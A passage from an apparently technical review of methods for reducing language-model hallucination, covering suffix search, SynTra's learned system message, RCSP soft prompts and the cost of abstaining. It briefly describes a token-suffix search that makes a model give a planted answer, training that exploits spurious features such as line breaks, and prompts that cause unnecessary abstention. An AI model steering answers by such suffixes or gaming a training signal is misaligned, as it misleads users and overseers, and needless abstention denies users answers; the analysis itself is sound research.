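| Rewritten halfway through | 96.7% | 83.3% | 100% |

Rewriting the suffix only at the end was less effective, with a success rate of 70% on Gemma 2 2B. When Llama 3.1 8B did the rewriting, the success rate was 83.3% if it rewrote the suffix halfway through and zero if it did so only at the end.

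The halfway version did not end with a noticeably lower loss, so loss does not explain why it transferred so much better. The larger model probably recognised some German in the suffix and wrote something close to a request for German, which any capable model can follow. If so, the search mainly found an instruction that a person could have written in a few seconds. That might still be worthwhile for consistency, where nobody knows the best wording in advance. But the search keeps changing tokens after the rewrite, so the final suffix may be less readable than the rewritten one.

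### Searching for more consistent summaries

No study found so far both searches for suffix tokens that make summaries more consistent and measures the summaries' relevance and fluency. The claim that such a suffix can improve consistency without harming relevance or fluency has therefore not been tested directly.

The closest experiment uses readable text and no gradients. In *CriSPO*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare summaries with human references, criticise the summaries on aspects such as length and style, and rewrite the prompt. They used four models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, on four summarisation datasets. For Llama 3, the average single-word ROUGE score rose from 38.9 with a hand-written prompt to 46.8. OPRO, which uses only scores, reached 43.2.

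In an optional second stage called Automatic Suffix Tuning, He and colleagues keep the finished prompt fixed and optimise a plain-language suffix to improve a second metric. They used it to optimise AlignScore alongside ROUGE, and report that it can improve a new metric with little or no loss on the old one. Keeping the main prompt fixed is sensible because it preserves most of what the first stage achieved. But ROUGE is only a rough measure of relevance, and neither metric measures fluency directly.

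They rank the candidates on each metric and average the ranks, which avoids having to put the scores on a common scale but also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose one suffix has an AlignScore of 0.90 and a ROUGE of 0.300, and another has 0.70 and 0.301. Each comes first on one metric and second on the other, so they tie, although the first is much more consistent and practically equal on ROUGE. An operator could avoid this by setting a minimum ROUGE and choosing the suffix with the highest AlignScore among those that meet it.

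A token search for summaries would also be difficult because it needs a loss with a gradient. Ho and colleagues could aim for a single short answer, but a document has many good summaries, and using one of them as the target would reward its exact wording. A low loss on the opening words also does not guarantee much about the rest of the response. When Ho and colleagues changed their target from the answer and a full stop to the answer and "because", the flip rate on 60 items fell from 100% to 75%, and the typical response grew from one word to 88. In the failures, the model gave the planted answer and then argued against it. Penalising the model's original answer also lowered the flip rate, from 99.6% to about 82%.

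Akar's loss does not need a target text. He averaged the difference between a model's activations on German and English versions of the same examples, added this vector to the activations just before the response, and searched for a suffix that reproduced the resulting activations. In searches for one prompt at a time on Gemma 2 2B, this produced German answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% when the target was a fixed German opening. A researcher could try the same method with pairs of consistent and inconsistent summaries of the same documents. That difference is probably much harder to capture in one vector than a change of language, and the search would still need a separate term, like the quality loss of Li and colleagues, to keep the summaries relevant and fluent.

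## Learning a system message from an artificial task

It is hard to define a loss for summaries, so Jones and colleagues trained on an artificial task with one right answer and then used the result on real documents. Their method, SynTra (Synthetic Transfer), learns vectors that extend the system message without changing the model's weights. They also fine-tuned the weights on the same data, so their study is the most direct early comparison of the two approaches.

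### Finding names in a list

A model summarising a meeting might mention a "fixed liability response", a term nobody used. To catch this, a program would have to identify the phrase as worth checking and then determine whether it is real. A person or an LLM judge could do this, but consulting one at every step of an optimisation would be slow and expensive. Jones and colleagues therefore looked for a task on which models often hallucinate and a simple program can catch every hallucination.

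In the names-retrieval task, the model is given a list of 100 random names and must return the first five whose first name starts with a given letter, in list order, or all of them if there are fewer than five. An answer contains a hallucination if it includes a name that is not on the list. For example, if the list is Elis Smith, Joe James and Ella Towns, a model asked for names starting with E might answer "Elis Smith, Elanor James, Ella Towns". A program can detect that Elanor James is invented by checking each name against the list, without having to interpret paraphrases.

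The study's two main models were Orca and Vicuna 1.1, which other teams had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama model with 13 billion weights. Both gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time, and more than 83% of their answers included a name that was not on the list. Jones and colleagues had first asked models to reverse the words of a sentence or to alternate words from two sentences. The models did badly at these tasks too, but their mistakes, such as joining the two sentences end to end, did not look like hallucinations.

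Checking names against the list gives only a yes or a no, which has no gradient. The prompt therefore fixes the order of the names so that only one output is right, and the loss is −log of the probability the model assigns to that output. This loss penalises omissions as well as inventions, because an answer of only "Elis Smith" contains no invented names but is still wrong. SynTra trains for exact retrieval, a stricter goal than avoiding invented names. On new lists, the trained models made fewer errors of both kinds.

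### The learned vectors and the combined loss

Every version of the models, including the originals, had the same written system message. It described an honest and conservative system that answers "using only the provided context". Any gain from training is therefore a gain over models that already had a sensible instruction, although another wording might have worked better.

SynTra appends ten vectors to this message. Each contains 5,120 numbers, the same as a token embedding in these models, so the optimiser adjusts 51,200 numbers in total, about one for every 250,000 model weights. Jones and colleagues expected the vectors to act as a high-level instruction that would carry over to other tasks.

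The loss has two parts:

L_names = average of −log p(correct list | prompt)

L_ref = average of KL(new output distribution, original output distribution)

L = α × L_names + (1 − α) × L_ref

L_ref is an average across 50,000 reference prompts, each with a passage and a question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Half also include an instruction to explain the reasoning or think step by step, which makes the outputs more varied. L_ref keeps the outputs on these prompts close to the originals, which makes the optimiser less likely to exploit accidental features of the names task. It could also preserve any hallucinations that the original model produces on the reference prompts, but Jones and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in practice.

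The full method sets α to 0.5, and setting it to 1 trains on name lists alone. The paper's main text gives 0 for name lists alone, but its formula and appendix imply 1. Every run used 100,000 examples, so adding reference prompts halved the number of name lists. Learning the system message used one A100 graphics processor, and fine-tuning used four.

The researchers chose the learning rate and the number of vectors (1, 10 or 20) by measuring Orca's hallucination rate on separate examples from one of the real tasks, MS MARCO. They reused these settings for Vicuna. For fine-tuning, they copied the Vicuna developers' settings, so the learned message had an advantage on Orca. Later soft prompts are often longer. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), which trains them with an explicit penalty for hallucination, uses 40 vectors for Gemma 3 12B and 128 for Llama 3.1 8B.

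### Results on real documents

Jones and colleagues tested the models on three tasks. In MS MARCO, the models answered 1,000 search queries using ten retrieved passages for each. In QMSum, they answered 852 questions about meeting transcripts. In ACI-Bench, they turned 207 conversations between doctors and patients into clinical reports with four headings.

GPT-4 listed the unsupported parts of each output and graded it from 0 to 10. Anything below 10 counted as a hallucination. These are the hallucination rates:

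| Model | What training changed | Training prompts | MS MARCO | QMSum | ACI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Nothing | None | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Orca | System message | Names | 9.9% | 16.2% | 44.8% | 23.6% |
| Orca | System message | Names and reference | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| Orca | All weights | Names | 23.7% | 24.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Orca | All weights | Names and reference | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
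| Vicuna | Nothing | None | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna | System message | Names | 26.2% | 35.7% | 83.1% | 48.3% |
| Vicuna | System message | Names and reference | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names | 51.3% | 56.9% | 66.3% | 58.2% |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names and reference | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

With the full method, the learned message lowered Orca's average hallucination rate from 25.8% to 18.3%. Most of this reduction came from the clinical reports, where the rate fell by 18.4 points, compared with 1.7 on MS MARCO and 2.3 on QMSum. The rates on those last two tasks have standard errors of 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the changes could easily be due to chance.

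Vicuna's average hallucination rate fell only from 35.9% to 33.4%. The rate fell by 7.9 points on the clinical reports and 1.6 on MS MARCO, but rose by 1.9 on QMSum. Each of these changes could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning raised Orca's hallucination rate by 7.4 points on MS MARCO and 9.9 on QMSum, even with the reference prompts. Both increases are too large to be chance. Yet fine-tuning did better than the learned message on the artificial names task. An operator therefore can't use scores on an artificial task to decide which method will work better on real documents.

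On Vicuna, the two methods averaged nearly the same, at 33.4% for the message and 33.7% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better on MS MARCO and QMSum, and the message did better on the clinical reports. The evidence that changing the prompt works better than changing the weights therefore comes from Orca, and the researchers had tuned the message's settings for that model. Better settings might also have prevented some of the damage from fine-tuning.

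With a judging prompt from earlier research, GPT-4 found hallucinations in fewer than 3% of outputs, a rate Jones and colleagues considered far too low. They replaced the prompt with a stricter one that resembles those used to test commercial products. The new prompt is proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly, and the paper doesn't report how often the resulting verdicts agreed with people's. The comparisons between methods are more reliable than the hallucination rates, provided the judge makes similar mistakes on each method's outputs.

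### What the clinical reports lost

A model can hallucinate less simply by including fewer details. To check for this, Jones and colleagues used a Microsoft service to count the grounded entities in each report (those that also appear in the conversation) and the ungrounded ones. The service recognises medical terms, such as diagnoses, symptoms and drug names, as well as quantities. The table gives the average number per report. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the share of terms that were grounded:

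| Model | Version | Ungrounded | Grounded | Ungrounded lost | Grounded lost | Grounded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Original | 9.9 | 17.2 | – | – | 63% |
| Orca | Learned message | 8.0 | 16.9 | 19.2% | 1.4% | 68% |
| Orca | Fine-tuned, with reference prompts | 6.3 | 15.1 | 36.5% | 12.2% | 71% |
| Orca | Fine-tuned on names alone | 2.0 | 5.8 | 79.4% | 66.2% | 74% |
| Vicuna | Original | 9.4 | 17.6 | – | – | 65% |
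| Vicuna | Learned message | 6.3 | 15.0 | 32.3% | 14.8% | 70% |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned, with reference prompts | 5.3 | 14.5 | 43.2% | 17.6% | 73% |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned on names alone | 1.4 | 0.2 | 84.9% | 99.0% | 12% |

(Both learned messages are from training with reference prompts. The paper's text gives 36.5% instead of 32.3% for the ungrounded terms that Vicuna lost with its learned message, but the average counts support the lower figure.)

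With its learned message, Orca produced nearly a fifth fewer ungrounded terms (1.9 fewer per report) and almost as many grounded ones (0.3 fewer). Vicuna produced about a third fewer ungrounded terms (3.1 fewer per report) but also a seventh fewer grounded ones (2.6 fewer).

The grounded share hides this cost. Orca has its highest share, 74%, after fine-tuning on names alone, although it then produces only a third of the grounded terms it used to. To see why, let G and U be the original numbers of grounded and ungrounded terms, and let g and u be the fractions of each that remain. Then

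new grounded share = gG / (gG + uU)

This depends on the ratio g/u, not on the sizes of g and u. For Orca fine-tuned on names alone, g is 0.338 and u is 0.206, a ratio of 1.64. For the learned message, g is 0.986 and u is 0.808, a ratio of 1.22, so its grounded share is lower even though it keeps nearly all the grounded terms. If fine-tuning had kept only 3.38% of the grounded terms and 2.06% of the ungrounded ones, the share would still be 74%. Subtracting ungrounded terms from grounded ones gives a more sensible ranking here, with 8.9 for the learned message, 7.3 for the original Orca and 3.8 after fine-tuning on names alone.

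The term counts do not always agree with GPT-4's verdicts. When training included reference prompts, fine-tuning removed more of Orca's ungrounded terms than the learned message did, yet GPT-4 found hallucinations in 47.0% of the fine-tuned model's reports and 28.6% of those written with the learned message. GPT-4 found no hallucinations in 71% of the reports written with the learned message, although they contained an average of eight ungrounded terms. Many of these terms were probably harmless. A report may use a medical word where the patient used an everyday one, and the software also makes mistakes, such as finding "rib" inside "prescribe". Neither measure establishes how many real errors each method removed.

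The published version of the paper adds two newer models, Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights. The learned message reduced ungrounded terms by 21.2% and grounded terms by 6.2% in the smaller model, and by 49.1% and 38.1% in the larger one. Jones and colleagues call these results comparable to those for Orca and Vicuna, but losing more than a third of the grounded terms would be a serious problem in a clinical report. They did not run the GPT-4 test on either model.

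For MS MARCO and QMSum, the researchers compared the outputs with human-written references. With the learned message, ROUGE-L on MS MARCO rose from 25.3 to 29.7 for Orca and from 22.1 to 23.8 for Vicuna. On QMSum it barely changed for either model. Llama 2 13B had the largest gain on MS MARCO, from 13.0 to 20.5, but on QMSum its score for single-word overlap with the references fell from 30.7 to 26.7, which again suggests that it left things out.

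Jones and colleagues take the higher overlap with the references on MS MARCO as further evidence of less hallucination, because invented content should not appear in the references. Their own results weaken this argument, since fine-tuning Orca on names alone raised its ROUGE-L on MS MARCO from 25.3 to 28.8 but nearly doubled its hallucination rate, from 12.2% to 23.7%. The ROUGE scores are better evidence that the learned message did not make most answers less relevant. The researchers did not calculate these scores for the clinical reports, where hallucination fell most, or measure fluency directly on any task.

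### Line breaks as a false sign of hallucination

A correct answer in the names task is a list on one line, whereas a wrong answer may contain line breaks. Training can therefore lower the loss by making line breaks less likely, even if the model invents names just as often. Jones and colleagues call features like this spurious attributes. Avoiding line breaks could do harm on a real task, where a model might write "The items are:" and then stop instead of starting a new line.

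These are the results for the clinical reports, which normally need line breaks because they have four headings:

| Version | Orca: reports with line breaks | Orca: hallucination | Vicuna: reports with line breaks | Vicuna: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 47.0% | 83.1% | 50.2% |
| Message, names alone | 86.5% | 44.8% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| Message, with reference prompts | 88.4% | 28.6% | 57.0% | 42.3% |
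| Fine-tuned, names alone | 16.9% | 45.4% | 22.7% | 66.3% |
| Fine-tuned, with reference prompts | 77.8% | 47.0% | 82.6% | 50.5% |

Training on names alone removed most line breaks in three of the four cases, and the reference prompts restored many of them. Vicuna's results with the learned message fit the explanation well. Without reference prompts, it lost most of its line breaks and its hallucination rate rose to 83.1%. With them, it recovered about half of the lost line breaks and hallucinated less than the original.

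Orca's results fit this explanation less well. The reference prompts hardly changed how often its learned message produced line breaks, but cut hallucination from 44.8% to 28.6%. Fine-tuning on names alone removed most of Orca's line breaks without increasing hallucination on this task. Line breaks are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the hallucinations. Jones and colleagues chose to study line breaks because they are easy to count, and suggest that the reference prompts also counteract other behaviours learned by accident that nobody has identified.

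They also suggest that fine-tuning transferred badly to Orca because it picks up more of these lessons than a learned message does. The line-break results support this explanation for Orca but not for Vicuna. With reference prompts, the fine-tuned Vicuna kept nearly all its line breaks, while Vicuna with the learned message lost almost a third.

Later work supports the use of reference prompts in general. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) finds that mixing harmless examples of a model's own outputs into fine-tuning preserves its abilities. L_ref does much the same by keeping the model close to its original outputs. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason a KL term might help. It argues that staying close to the original model limits how much information about the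 prompt affects the output, which discourages reliance on incidental details such as phrasing. This argument is about details of the input, so it may not apply to line breaks, which are a feature of the output.

### Later training on artificial data

Jones and colleagues tested only one way of changing the weights, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Here the answers were lists of names. A model trained on 100,000 examples of such a narrow task might well get worse at writing clinical reports, so fine-tuning was a weak baseline for the learned message.

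Gentler training on artificial data can work. In *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to find the number paired with a given key in lists of number pairs. They went through 350 examples twice and changed only the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different positions in the text. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Jones and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Mistral became better at finding answers near the end of a set of 20 documents. After similar training on 150 harder examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 10.5% when the answer was in the tenth document.

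This training barely changed Mistral's closed-book accuracy on TriviaQA, which went from 47.6% to 47.7%, while fine-tuning on three other long-document datasets lowered it by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Xiong and colleagues suspect this is because those datasets contain facts, while theirs contains only numbers. The names task also contains no facts.

Xiong and colleagues also found a way to stop a model from learning accidental features of the format. They put an answer template in the prompt, such as "The value of key 2931 is" followed by a blank, to give the model the wording of its answer. The loss on the phrasing is then small, so training mainly teaches the model to find the right number. Models trained with templates did better than those trained without. A similar template might have reduced the problem with line breaks in SynTra.

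Their study measured correct answers, not hallucinations in long outputs, and the gain disappeared when the other documents were on the same subject as the question. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, ran a test closer to SynTra's. They had GPT-4o write short passages and questions around 10,000 known answers, then used these to train models with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

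They then tested the models on summarising news (XSum), simplifying text (WikiLarge) and answering questions at length from a document (CLAPNQ). The table gives the share of outputs in which the checker MiniCheck found every statement supported:

| Model | Training | XSum | WikiLarge | CLAPNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 64.2% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 62.2% | 74.2% | 55.3% |
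| Llama 3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 84.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 63.4% | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 55.2% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 86.1% | 65.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on artificial data made long outputs less consistent on all three tasks, just as it had made Orca worse on two real tasks. Reinforcement learning on the same data also changed the weights, but it made long outputs more consistent. The problem that Jones and colleagues found may therefore come from supervised training on a narrow task rather than from changing the weights.

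Reinforcement learning can also teach a habit that, like the missing line breaks, suits the artificial task but makes outputs worse on real ones. When Si and colleagues rewarded only correct short answers, Llama 3 learned to copy fragments of the document even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o rated the model's long outputs 23.5 out of 100, down from 64.3 before training.

To prevent it, they made the model write a long answer followed by a short one, and rewarded both. The reward for the long answer depended on whether the model could still find the right short answer when given the long answer instead of the document. This favours long answers that contain the necessary information, so it protects relevance as well as consistency. With this reward and another for following the required format, the quality rating rose to 79.7.

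In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast with questions that take several steps to answer. They generated artificial data about invented people from fixed rules, without a language model. Reinforcement learning on this data improved answers to real questions, raising the F1 score of a model with 0.6 billion weights by 56% to 131%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions helped only on the artificial questions. The reinforcement learning used a KL term of zero, so this kind of training can transfer without the safeguard that SynTra needed. However, they tested question answering, not summarisation.

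In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a running summary for a second, frozen model. They argue that rewarding a summary only for predicting what will be useful later encourages the model to invent plausible details, so they added a second reward for keeping it tied to the previous summary and the latest input. Their reinforcement learning produced better-grounded summaries than supervised fine-tuning or the prompting methods they tried.

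These results weaken the case for changing the prompt instead of the weights, but none of them compares SynTra's learned message with reinforcement learning on the same artificial data. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) suggests that a learned prompt may be better when a model generalises better from its context than from changes to its weights. This might be true of Orca. In general, though, the paper describes training the weights as equally or more effective, even with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Jones and colleagues did not try LoRA, though they list it as a possible improvement.

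### Using SynTra with newer models

*Finetune-RAG* (2025) presents a method for training models to resist misleading documents. It criticises SynTra for not helping a model tell accurate documents from misleading ones, which matters when a search system chooses the documents. The criticism is correct, but SynTra has a different aim. In the names task, the list is right by definition, so training rewards only agreement with the source.

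The models are a more serious limitation. Orca and Vicuna date from 2023 and could handle only 2,048 tokens of prompt and output combined. The researchers tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, because nothing larger fitted in their processor's memory while they were learning the vectors. They suggested searching for a system message written in ordinary text, which might generalise better, but did not try it.

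Newer models may also be too good at the artificial task. SynTra needs a task on which the model often hallucinates, because otherwise there is little to learn from. Xiong and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already found the right number about 99% of the time in their simpler task. They had to make the keys longer and more alike before training could help. In their preprint, Jones and colleagues say they do not know which properties of a task make the training carry over, so an operator who needs a harder task has to find it by trial and error.

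## Learning when to answer and when to abstain

In SynTra's artificial task, the prompt always contained the right answer, so the model never had a reason to abstain. In closed-book question answering, the model may not know the answer, and then "I don't know" is the best output available. A soft prompt for this task has to improve both the model's answers and its decisions about when to answer. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* presents a method for training such a prompt, called Responsible Contrastive Soft Prompting (RCSP).

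### Abstaining first, then answering

RCSP trains on two sets of questions. The contrastive set has 8,000 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark of plausible hallucinations, and 600 from TruthfulQA. Each comes with a right answer f and a wrong answer h. The utility set has 27,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, with right answers only. If a is an abstention such as "I don't know", the loss is the sum of two parts:

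L_contrast = (1 − μ) × CE(a) + μ × CE(f) − λ × CE(h) + β₁ × KL

L_utility = CE(f) + β₂ × KL

CE(y) is the cross-entropy of y, which falls as y becomes more likely.

- (1 − μ) × CE(a), the abstention target, rewards the model for abstaining.
- μ × CE(f), the factual target, rewards it for the right answer.
- −λ × CE(h) penalises the hallucinated answer. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as this answer becomes less likely.
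- The KL terms keep the probabilities of the answer's tokens close to what they were without the soft prompt.

For Gemma 3 12B, the weight μ rises from 0.4 to 0.9 over roughly the first 60% of training, so abstaining starts with more weight than the right answer and ends with a ninth as much. For Llama 3.1 8B, μ reaches 1, which removes the abstention target. The schedule is meant to teach the model caution first without making it too cautious to be useful.

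The loss does not depend on whether the model knows the answer, because every contrastive question has both targets. Some fine-tuning methods instead test the model first and use "I don't know" only for questions it gets wrong. With RCSP, any ability to distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't has to come from the model itself, perhaps because it is easier to raise the probability of a half-known answer than of an unknown one.

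The penalty on hallucinated answers has no lower limit, even with the KL term. If the original model gives a wrong token a probability of one half, and the soft prompt cuts this to zero while keeping the other tokens' probabilities in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.69. The wrong answers used in training come from the benchmarks, so training may suppress mistakes that Gemma and Llama would not have made.

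For Gemma, training adjusts 1,157,120 numbers, about 0.009% of the model's parameter count. The 40 vectors account for only 153,600 of these. The remainder exactly matches the size of a small network that generates the vectors during training, which an operator could discard afterwards.

### Results on five datasets

The researchers tested the prompts on new questions from HaluEval and TruthfulQA and on three datasets that they had not used in training: WebQuestions (questions people typed into Google), MedHallu (medical research) and SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 graded each response as right, wrong or an abstention. These are the percentages without and with the soft prompt:

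| Model | Dataset | Wrong | Abstained | Right | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | HaluEval | 58.0 → 55.0 | 4.0 → 6.0 | 38.0 → 39.0 | 38.8 → 40.2 |
| Gemma | TruthfulQA | 67.7 → 65.9 | 1.4 → 2.8 | 30.9 → 31.3 | 31.1 → 31.8 |
| Gemma | WebQuestions | 40.0 → 37.3 | 5.0 → 6.7 | 55.0 → 56.0 | 56.4 → 57.9 |
| Gemma | MedHallu | 62.0 → 57.7 | 9.0 → 12.7 | 29.0 → 29.7 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Gemma | SimpleQA | 87.2 → 86.3 | 3.8 → 3.3 | 9.0 → 10.3 | 9.2 → 10.5 |
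| Llama | HaluEval | 59.7 → 60.7 | 6.3 → 1.3 | 34.0 → 38.0 | 35.1 → 38.3 |
| Llama | TruthfulQA | 76.5 → 71.4 | 1.4 → 3.7 | 22.1 → 24.9 | 22.3 → 25.4 |
| Llama | WebQuestions | 52.0 → 41.3 | 3.0 → 7.0 | 45.0 → 51.7 | 45.7 → 53.5 |
| Llama | MedHallu | 67.3 → 64.3 | 10.7 → 16.7 | 22.0 → 19.0 | 23.2 → 20.7 |
| Llama | SimpleQA | 90.7 → 92.0 | 2.7 → 0.7 | 6.7 → 7.3 | 6.8 → 7.4 |

The F-score, the harmonic mean of overall and conditional accuracy, rose in nine of the ten tests, mostly by one to three points. In those nine, RCSP also beat three kinds of handwritten prompt. The first adds the sentence "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer". The second, EmoPrompt, adds an emotional appeal. The researchers averaged its results over 11 such phrases, although an operator would use only the best. The third, Plan-and-Solve, is an instruction to make a plan and then work through it step by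 step.

To judge whether gains this small are real, we need to know how many questions the researchers used. They report 500 per dataset, except for the 217 in TruthfulQA's test set. But with 500 questions every rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, and many are not, such as 54.67%, which matches 164 of 300. Most of the results outside TruthfulQA are possible with 300 questions, so they probably used 300. Gemma's SimpleQA result without the soft prompt is possible with 500 questions but not 300, and Plan-and-Solve's TruthfulQA results are possible with 300 but not 217, so some comparisons probably involve different questions.

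With 300 questions, a rate near 40% has a standard error of 2.8 points. Comparing two prompts on the same questions is more precise. If 30 answers changed between right and not right, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. On the 1,117 questions in the four datasets other than SimpleQA, Gemma gave nine more right answers with the soft prompt, gave 34 fewer wrong answers and abstained 25 more times. The nine extra right answers could easily be chance, while the drop in wrong answers is more likely to be real.

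If the soft prompts had no effect, the F-score would rise in nine or more of ten independent tests only about 1% of the time. However, the ten results come from two soft prompts, one for each model. The researchers also chose these prompts from several candidates, and their description does not rule out that they based the choice partly on performance on the same questions used for the reported results.

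Abstaining can't produce more right answers, so those gains must have another source. On HaluEval and SimpleQA, Llama abstained less with the soft prompt and gave slightly more wrong answers. Neither model appears to have had instruction training (Gemma's label ends in "pt", for pretrained). Such models often ramble or repeat the question, which the judge counted as a wrong answer. Training on thousands of short answers may simply have taught them the expected format. The lack of instruction training would also explain why handwritten instructions did so poorly, and they might do better on a model trained to follow them.

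Llama's gain on WebQuestions, the largest, fits this explanation. The soft prompt produced 20 more right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones, but Plan-and-Solve did nearly as well, with 16 more right and 34 fewer wrong.

The researchers also retrained Gemma's prompt without each part of the loss and tested it on TruthfulQA:

| Version | Wrong | Right | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 67.7% | 30.9% | 31.1 |
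| Full RCSP | 65.9% | 31.3% | 31.8 |
| Fixed μ | 71.4% | 26.7% | 27.0 |
| No KL terms | 69.6% | 27.7% | 28.0 |
| No utility loss | 67.3% | 30.9% | 31.2 |
| No contrastive loss | 70.1% | 28.1% | 28.4 |

Fixing μ reduced the number of right answers the most, by ten. But Gemma abstained on four questions with a fixed μ and six with the schedule, so these results give no evidence that the schedule prevents excessive abstention. Removing the utility loss, which uses three quarters of the training questions, reduced right answers by one. Three of the four incomplete versions did worse than no soft prompt, so an operator who trained a soft prompt with poor settings could easily make the model worse.

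### How much a wrong answer has to cost

Llama's results on MedHallu show why an operator shouldn't choose a prompt by its F-score alone. Adding "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer" cut wrong answers from 67.33% to 47.33%. It also cut right answers from 22.00% to 15.33%, and the F-score fell from 23.24 to 18.85. If there were 300 questions, the counts are:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
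|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66 | 202 | 32 | 24.6% |
| "Reply 'I don't know'..." | 46 | 142 | 112 | 24.5% |
| RCSP | 57 | 193 | 50 | 22.8% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 83 | 195 | 22 | 29.9% |

Suppose a right answer is worth one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer costs k points. The original prompt scores 66 − 202k, and the instruction scores 46 − 142k. The instruction is better when

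46 − 142k > 66 − 202k, or k > 20/60 = 1/3

If the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is more than about a third of the credit for a right one, the blunt instruction beats the original prompt, even though the instruction has a lower F-score. In medicine, k is surely much higher.

But both scores are negative when k is one third, so a system that never answers would score higher than either. Plan-and-Solve does better than either until k reaches about 0.43, above which it also scores lower than never answering. So the blunt instruction is never the best choice if the operator can also use Plan-and-Solve or leave medical questions unanswered.

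The two break-even points are nearly the same because the instruction did not make Llama abstain selectively. It removed 60 wrong answers and 20 right ones, about the same as withholding 80 of the original 268 answers at random. RCSP did worse on this dataset, removing nine right answers and nine wrong ones, so it beats the original prompt only if k is above 1.

An operator can run the same check on any cautious prompt by dividing the number of right answers it loses by the number of wrong answers it removes. This ratio is the value of k at which the prompt breaks even. Withholding answers at random would give the original ratio of right to wrong answers, so a selective prompt will give a lower one.

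### Abstention from a single learned word

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained only one vector, the embedding of a new token. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs about hallucinations, replaced the word "hallucinations" with the token throughout, and optimised the embedding so that a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct predicted the paragraphs well. The training included no questions or answers. They then used the system message to tell the model not to generate whatever the token stood for.

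Telling the model not to generate the token reduced wrong answers on 1,000 closed-book HotpotQA questions from 28.7% to 21.9%, but it also reduced right answers from 25.1% to 17.6%. Wrong answers rose to 31.2% when the message told the model to generate the token, so the vector had clearly captured something about hallucination. But the plain instruction "Do not generate hallucinations" reduced wrong answers further, to 19.1%, and right answers to 15.5%.

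Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested an instruction to abstain when the supplied passages did not contain enough information. The three frozen models had 3.8 to 8 billion weights. When the passages did contain the answer, the instruction cut the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, 45.8% had been right. Here are the ratios for all these prompts, calculated from the published figures:

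| Prompt | Right answers lost per wrong answer removed | With random withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply 'I don't know'...", MedHallu | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Learned token, HotpotQA | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| "Do not generate hallucinations", HotpotQA | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Abstain if information is insufficient, with good passages | 0.84 | 1.32 |

Only Setiawan's instruction was clearly selective, possibly because a model can check whether a passage contains an answer more easily than whether its own memory is right. With this instruction, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage contained a fluent but false statement, because the information looked sufficient.

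An automatic search can produce prompts that encourage guessing. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a prompt that GEPA generated for coding requests with missing details. The prompt told the model to infer the most likely intended behaviour, and the resulting code still failed. A system message built from separately optimised guidelines helped the model detect that the request was incomplete.

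### Counting unnecessary abstentions

An abstention is unnecessary if the model would have answered correctly. The simplest way to find out is to ask again without allowing it to abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using logic questions whose answers were all true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered the accuracy of three inexpensive commercial models by an average of 19.8 points. When the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions to which they had replied "Unknown".

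Ling and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias rather than an inability. But guessing would get half of the questions right. If the models knew a share s of the answers and guessed the rest, s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.66, so s is about a third. Most of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty. A stronger sign of bias is that the models chose random words such as "Cerulean" nearly as often as "Unknown". The extra option made little difference on multiple-choice questions.

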